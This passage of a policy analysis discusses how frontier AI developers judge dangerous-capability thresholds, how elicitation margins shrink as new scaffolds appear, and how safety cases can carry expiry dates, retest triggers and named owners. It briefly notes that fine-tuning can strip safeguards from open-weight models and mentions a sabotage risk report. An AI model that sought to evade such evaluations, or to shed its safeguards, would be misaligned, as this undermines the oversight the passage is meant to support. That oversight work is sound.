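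Claude Opus 4 reached this stage in May 2025. Anthropic released it under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic was concerned that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's report on the decision, the model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the proxy tasks. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. It would then have to return to an inability argument, and the quality of elicitation would matter again.

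OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5* system card reports the same choice for the next model. A LessWrong post, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, points out that ChatGPT agent scored about the same as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so the scores alone don't explain the change. The post says OpenAI's safeguards were now "load-bearing" for the first time, because the company's case for safety depended on them.

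In cybersecurity, the margin ran out over three successive coding models. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* placed that model below High but predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* repeated both the judgement and the prediction. In February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* said that OpenAI was treating the new model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This ended the inability argument for the series less than three months after OpenAI's first warning. The following month, OpenAI extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

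Public statements can obscure the reason for such a decision. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Altman's wording suggests that tests had demonstrated the capability, but the system card reports an unresolved doubt.

Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It judged the model to be below its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling out that capability was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage instead of relying on those assessments alone.

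These decisions show that developers can act sensibly without settling whether elicitation was adequate. But the same question arises at the next threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it also had to rule out the need for stronger protections, and that conclusion depended on elicitation too. In addition, a developer can take this precaution only if it has effective safeguards ready. Anthropic had started preparing its own before it knew whether it would need them.

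### Improvements after release

A test that was adequate in January can be out of date by June because people publish new scaffolds and tools. The gains from these also add up. A scaffold that adds six points and a debugging tool that adds seven would each leave the model that scored 20% well below the threshold, but together they might raise its score to 33%.

The developer can use the margin to estimate how long a test result will last. Let *r* be the points reserved for chance and for methods the testers missed, and *g* the points that new methods are expected to add each month. The number of months before the margin runs out is:

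(T − s − r) / g

If the developer reserves 18 points and expects new methods to add two points a month, the 20% score lasts (50 − 20 − 18) / 2 = 6 months. A score of 45% would last only two and a half months, even with nothing in reserve. The monthly figure is the weakest part of the estimate because progress may come in jumps.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used calendar time to deal with this uncertainty. A preliminary check looked for signs that a model was notably more capable than the last one and so needed a full assessment. One sign was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Another was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no better metric. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could also choose to limit further training to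 less than the usual fourfold increase.

Testing more often can lead to rushed work. Anthropic's original testing interval was three months, and it once finished three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid this. A developer that retests frequently but carelessly could get a series of scores that are all too low.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A much better scaffold for an already released model would not clearly trigger that analysis, so the public might have to wait for the next regular report.

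The EU Code suggests more varied triggers for retesting, including changes in the computing power used to run the model and in its "affordances", such as tools. It also obliges signatories to monitor models after release, for example through public leaderboards, software repositories and bug bounties. According to *AI Act Documents*, signatories must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Outsiders could therefore discover that a margin has shrunk before the developer does.

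METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine company policies that address how often to test and seven that address elicitation. At least two therefore set out a testing schedule without covering elicitation. A company that repeats a weak test on schedule may keep getting the same misleading result.

### What the safety case should carry

For the 20% model, the developer could attach this record to the bounded statement. The figures are invented.

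| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | No combination of methods available to a novice before 1 July gets the model to 20 of the 40 flaws. |
| Margin on 1 January | 30 points, of which 18 cover chance and missed methods and 12 cover later improvements |
| Expiry date | 1 July. The developer restricts access on that date unless a new test supports the statement. |
| Triggers for an earlier test | Anyone gets the model to 14 flaws, the product gains a new tool, or users gain access to fine-tuning. |
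| Person responsible | The head of security, who can restrict access without approval from the sales department |
| Deadline | Retest within two weeks of a trigger. Add safeguards or withdraw the model within two days if it reaches 20 flaws. |

The expiry date matters because developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, which Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater for their own emergency plan. With a date set, someone has to justify keeping the model available after it passes, instead of the model staying available until someone makes a successful case for restricting it.

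Naming a person prevents each department from assuming that another is watching the leaderboards. The Code requires signatories to define responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation and to give appropriate resources to the people who hold it. In the example, the head of security would need a budget for retesting as well as the authority to act on the result.

A bounded assumption is easier to monitor than a long argument about effort, because the person responsible can run a new scaffold and compare the score with 50%. The statement "the testers used every public tool on the agreed list in January" will still be true in June, when the list is out of date, so a subclaim built from such records can seem sound after its conclusion has become false.

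But no one has to check an assumption, and a breach reveals little about what went wrong. If a new scaffold raises the score to 35%, a developer with a supported subclaim can see which evidence the scaffold affects and what to retest. The developer can combine the advantages by making the bounded statement a subclaim, supported by the record of typical gains and the original elicitation evidence.

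### Models with open weights

An expiry date has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights, because people can keep running copies after the developer withdraws its own version. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight than one for a model the developer can take offline. They also warn that monitoring may not detect harm from copies in time.

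If new methods kept adding two points a month, the model that scored 20% would reach the 50% threshold after 15 months, and any margin would eventually run out. Gains may level off, and better defences may make an old model less dangerous, but the developer would need evidence for either claim. The developer should also measure the margin from the score the model reaches after a capable attacker fine-tunes it. If fine-tuning raised the score from 20% to 32%, only 18 of the 30 points would remain.

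Safeguards are also harder to rely on if a developer releases a model's weights. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that tests of safeguards might then be difficult or impossible to pass, because users could probably remove the protections by fine-tuning. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability may therefore have to keep the weights private.

The developer could start by offering the model only through an online service, which the EU Code lists as an example of a safety measure. Over six or 12 months, it could see how much new scaffolds and tools raised the score. If the gains were small and had levelled off, it would have better evidence for the bound before taking a step it could not reverse.
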